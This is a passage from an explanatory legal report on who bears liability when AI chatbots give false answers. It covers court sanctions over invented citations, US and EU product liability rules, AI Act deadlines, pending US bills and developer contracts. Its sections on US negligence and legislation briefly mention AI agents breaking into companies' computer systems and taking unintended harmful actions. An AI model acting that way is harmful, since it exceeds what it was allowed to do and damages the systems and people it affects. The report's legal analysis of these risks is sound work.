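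Later penalties have gone beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama considered fines too weak a deterrent for invented citations, so she reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She sanctioned even those who had not used ChatGPT themselves, because they had put their names to filings without checking the citations.

The English High Court dealt with two such cases together in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research and his solicitor had relied on it, but the court still held the solicitor responsible and referred him to his regulator. It also said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such errors, which extends responsibility beyond the individual user to the organization.

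The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts have dealt with hallucinated material in filings. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 500 decisions from many countries, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The total shows that the problem is common enough for judges to expect it, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

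These rulings leave largely open whether developers are also responsible. A lawyer owes a duty to the court, and the court can punish a breach without asking why the model invented a case. OpenAI was not a party in *Mata*. A client who lost a case because of an invented citation could seek compensation separately.

### Foreseeability, warnings and the parties in each case

| Case | Was the error foreseeable? | Warnings or a chance to check | Developer and deployer |
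|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline should have taken care that its chatbot was accurate | A link to the correct policy did not help the airline | The customer sued only the deployer |
| Aesthetify, Hamm | Not decisive, because the company could influence the answers | Played no reported part | The clinic was the only defendant |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Knowing that errors were possible did not amount to negligence | Warnings helped OpenAI considerably | OpenAI was both |
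| Student's claim, Hangzhou | The provider had to take care, not prevent every error | Warnings and safeguards helped the provider | The student sued the chatbot's provider |
| Google, Munich | Not needed for an injunction, but the court saw a risk of repetition | Links did not help, and the court saw no sign of unreliability in the text | Google was both |

The results look less contradictory given what each plaintiff wanted. Walters and the student sought money, had not proved any loss and had to show fault. The German plaintiffs in Munich and Hamm asked the courts to stop a false statement. The Munich court applied a rule that a direct interferer must stop even if it was not at fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careful. If the publishers sued for lost sales, Google's precautions could matter much more.

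No court needed to decide whether false output is a defect or a result of the system's design. The judge in *Walters* knew that ChatGPT would sometimes produce falsehoods and asked whether OpenAI had responded reasonably. The Munich court treated the possibility of another false Overview as a reason to keep the injunction. In both cases, the predictability of errors affected what the company had to do about them but did not alone decide the outcome.

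Warnings seem to matter more when the reader has chosen to use a chatbot and has seen clear signs that it may be wrong. Riehl had seen several such signs. Someone using Google may have wanted only a list of links, a situation that TCI Rechtsanwälte calls "imposed AI". A warning also protects the reader better than it protects the subject of the falsehood. Walters and the Munich publishers could not have protected themselves by checking the answers, because other people were asking the questions.

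None of the rulings described here divides liability between a developer and a separate deployer. OpenAI, Google and xAI each ran a product built on its own model, so the courts had no second company to consider. Air Canada and Aesthetify were sole defendants, and their customers or critics did not need to find out who had built the chatbots. A sole defendant that had bought its chatbot from another company would have to pursue the supplier separately, and its chances would depend largely on what their contract said about errors.

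## How product liability, regulation and contracts divide responsibility

Product liability law lets an injured person claim against a product's maker, even without a contract between them. The person usually has to show that the product was defective. In US law, "defective" has a broader meaning than in the defect explanation of hallucinations, because a product can be defective even when it works exactly as its maker intended.

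Many American state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which recognizes three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Courts in some states instead ask whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

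In law, an error can therefore be both a result of a chatbot's design and a defect. A company that proves its chatbot ran as designed has answered only the claim of a manufacturing defect.

| Kind of defect | How it could apply to a false answer | What may be hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | A compiler bug drops the most probable word, so the software gives the second-best answer | That the bug affected this particular answer |
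| Design | The developer trained the model to guess, or left out a check that would have made it abstain | That the alternative was reasonable and would have prevented this error |
| Failure to warn | The developer knew that the model often misstates drug doses but warned only that AI can make mistakes | That a better warning would have changed what the user did |

Most hallucinations fit the row on design. An injured person could point to the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried, in which a model abstains if its two answers to the same question disagree. The developer could reply that the check makes the model more expensive to run and withholds some correct answers. The injured person would also need evidence that the check would have caught the error that harmed them, because it misses any error the model makes the same way twice.

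If no reasonable alternative design exists, a foreseeable hallucination is not a design defect, though the developer may still have to warn users about it. A warning does not normally excuse a developer that could reasonably have made the product safer.

A chatbot's answer may not count as part of a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots are now "being treated as products, not speech". A Florida judge took a middle position in 2025, allowing claims about defects in the Character.AI app but not about the ideas expressed in it. Hallucinations are hard to classify under this distinction because the words cause the harm, but the tendency to guess is part of the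 design.

American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so the sofa buyer who relied on an invented guarantee would have to use contract or consumer law to recover the $400.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and, like that law, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It expressly counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

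The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's false answer is also only information. The counterargument seems stronger, because the directive is concerned with damage that software causes "through its execution", and a model produces its answer by running. But the directive does not mention generated text, so courts will have to decide.

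A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including mistakes they make when not concentrating. A company therefore cannot assume that every user will check every answer. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

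These rules do not require perfect accuracy. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect more from an app that calculates doses than from a general chatbot. A product does not become defective just because a better one comes out, so an injured person could not win merely by showing that a newer model hallucinates less.

#### Which harms count

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work and data used even partly for work. Only people, not companies, can claim.

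Financial loss or a breach of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim under the directive. It would not have covered Jake Moffatt's airfare or the harm to the Munich publishers' reputation, and it will not cover the sofa. But if a medicine app gave a made-up dose and a patient ended up in the hospital, the patient could claim for the injury and lost income.

#### Which companies are liable

Suppose one company made the medicine app and another developed the model inside it. If a defect in the model made the app defective, both companies are liable, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions. This defence might succeed if, for example, the app maker had instructed the model to always give an answer.

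A pharmacist's failure to catch the wrong dose would not reduce what the two companies owe the patient, because the directive allows a reduction for the patient's fault but not for a third party's mistake. A manufacturer therefore cannot reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming a human reviewer, although the reviewer might be liable under other rules.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on a product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Merely using a model at work does not make it a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In his view, she does not become a manufacturer, but existing law still makes her responsible for mistakes in her letters.

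If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many leading developers are, the patient can also claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

#### Proof and undiscoverable risks

The patient must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

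A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. The defense looks weak for hallucinations, which researchers have described and measured for years. A company could not rely on it merely because nobody had predicted a specific error, such as a particular wrong dose. The defense would be stronger for a kind of failure that no one had observed before.

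Countries may restrict this defense. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

#### Countries that have adopted the directive

The directive does not apply directly, so each of the 27 member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (Covington, 2025). At least four had done so by 5 December. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia finished in June and July 2026, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament voted for its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules apply from 9 December and cover apps, cloud services and AI systems.

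Austria will probably be late. Its justice ministry had published a draft, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament. In August, Reed Smith counted 11 other countries with draft laws, and Slovakia and the Netherlands were the most advanced. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

If a country misses the deadline for adopting an EU directive, people injured there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until the country adopts it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. In the meantime, two patients in different countries with the same injury from the same app may have different rights.

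Even in Germany, the new rules cover only products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The old law still governs earlier ones. A product counts as new if it is substantially modified, including by a software update. Since developers often change the models behind their chatbots, courts may have to decide which updates are substantial.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

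### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets authorities penalize those that break them but, unlike a liability law, does not itself give an injured person compensation. Its main rules on accuracy apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for choosing job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping judges research the law.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, but it sets no general maximum error rate. Providers must also describe the system's limitations and design it so that a person can understand, override or stop it. The Act specifies that the person overseeing the system should be aware of automation bias.

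Deployers of such systems must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the records it generates automatically. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. An employee who has two minutes to review each draft and no power to reject the system's answer would hardly meet that standard.

The furniture retailer's assistant is not high-risk, and neither is an ordinary chatbot or a law firm's research tool. For these systems, the Act mainly requires that people who deal with them directly can tell they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to tell companies that build on these models about the models' capabilities and limitations.

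The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend the existing duties for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Information from developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
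| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a bank that assesses borrowers with AI does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for human oversight, and its supplier does not yet have to state the system's accuracy. The delay could also affect compensation claims. Under the product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, but an injured person cannot rely on this presumption if the rule does not yet apply.

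### Negligence and federal inquiries in the United States

No US federal statute specifically makes developers liable for false answers. People harmed by them mostly rely on state law, including negligence, which requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk.

Recent incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems have drawn attention to that requirement. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which legal experts expected foreseeability to be a main issue. A company that knew of a danger and did too little about it could be liable, but negligence may be hard to prove if the developer did not expect the behavior.

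Hallucinations are easier to deal with on this point, because developers test for them and publish the results. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candor, because public warnings show juries that a company knew of the risks. But such warnings can also help a company show that it took care, as OpenAI's did in the case Mark Walters brought against it.

정 reports that developers have also defended themselves by claiming free-speech protection for chatbots' answers and by invoking Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. VandeHei and Allen think Section 230 is unlikely to help, because the developer's own system creates the answer.

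The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These investigations do not establish that either company broke the law.

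The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and this power applies most clearly to what a company promises. In 2025, the agency took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. A seller that advertises "hallucination-free" answers runs a similar risk, which it could reduce by publishing a realistic error rate instead.

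### Bills that would make developers liable

Congress is considering several proposals, none of which is law. The most relevant to ordinary product liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it.

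The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. The wording Transformer describes fits an agent that breaks into a company's computers better than a chatbot that misstates a guarantee. The final text would determine whether a false statement counts as an "action".

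Transformer also describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Both would let the government block dangerous models, and Schiff's would require approval before an advanced model is released. They are mainly meant to prevent severe harm, so neither would do much for the customer with the broken sofa.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to make both the makers and the users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models. Such a rule would give deployers a reason to restrict what their agents can do, but it would not cover most hallucinations, because they don't involve misuse.

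### How contracts shift costs to deployers

The contract between a developer and a deployer often affects how they divide responsibility more than any of these laws do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers made the customer responsible for judging whether the output was accurate and suitable for its purpose. Anthropic's terms also left customers to decide where a person should review the output, and required them to tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

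Both companies promised to indemnify customers, meaning to defend them and cover certain costs, if someone claimed that the service infringed intellectual property. They made no similar general promise about false answers. OpenAI's terms also required the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own application. Both companies limited most damages to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits.

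Such a limit could leave the furniture retailer in the invented example to bear most of its loss. If the retailer had to compensate customers for 210 wrong answers a month at $50 each, it would pay $126,000 a year. Suppose it pays the developer $12,000 a year for the model. It could then recover less than a tenth of its loss, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract. It would probably recover nothing, because the developer never promised that the answers would be right.

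This arrangement makes sense for errors that only the retailer can prevent, such as those caused by an outdated warranty document, but less sense for the model's tendency to guess. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, a promised error rate on an agreed test, or notice before the model changes. A small shop will usually have to accept the standard terms, choose another supplier or buy insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check their contracts for indemnities and access to information, and to review whether their insurance covers the new EU liability.

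#### What a contract cannot change

A contract between a developer and a deployer does not bind an injured person who never agreed to it. American courts generally refuse to let a seller's disclaimer defeat a product liability claim for personal injury, even when the injured person bought the product. The EU directive goes further and forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability under the directive to the injured person.

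Suppose the patient who received the wrong dose is entitled to €100,000, and the developer's contract with the app maker limits damages to €20,000. If both companies are liable under the directive, the patient can still collect the full €100,000 from either one. This protects the patient if the app maker goes bankrupt.

The contract matters again when the companies divide the cost. If the app maker pays the patient, it can seek a contribution from the developer under national law. The directive expressly allows an app maker to give up that right when the software supplier is a very small or small company, so that one claim does not ruin the supplier. It has no such provision for a large developer. National law will determine whether the €20,000 limit holds between the two companies. If the limit holds, the app maker could bear €80,000 of the loss even when the model's training caused most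 of the problem.
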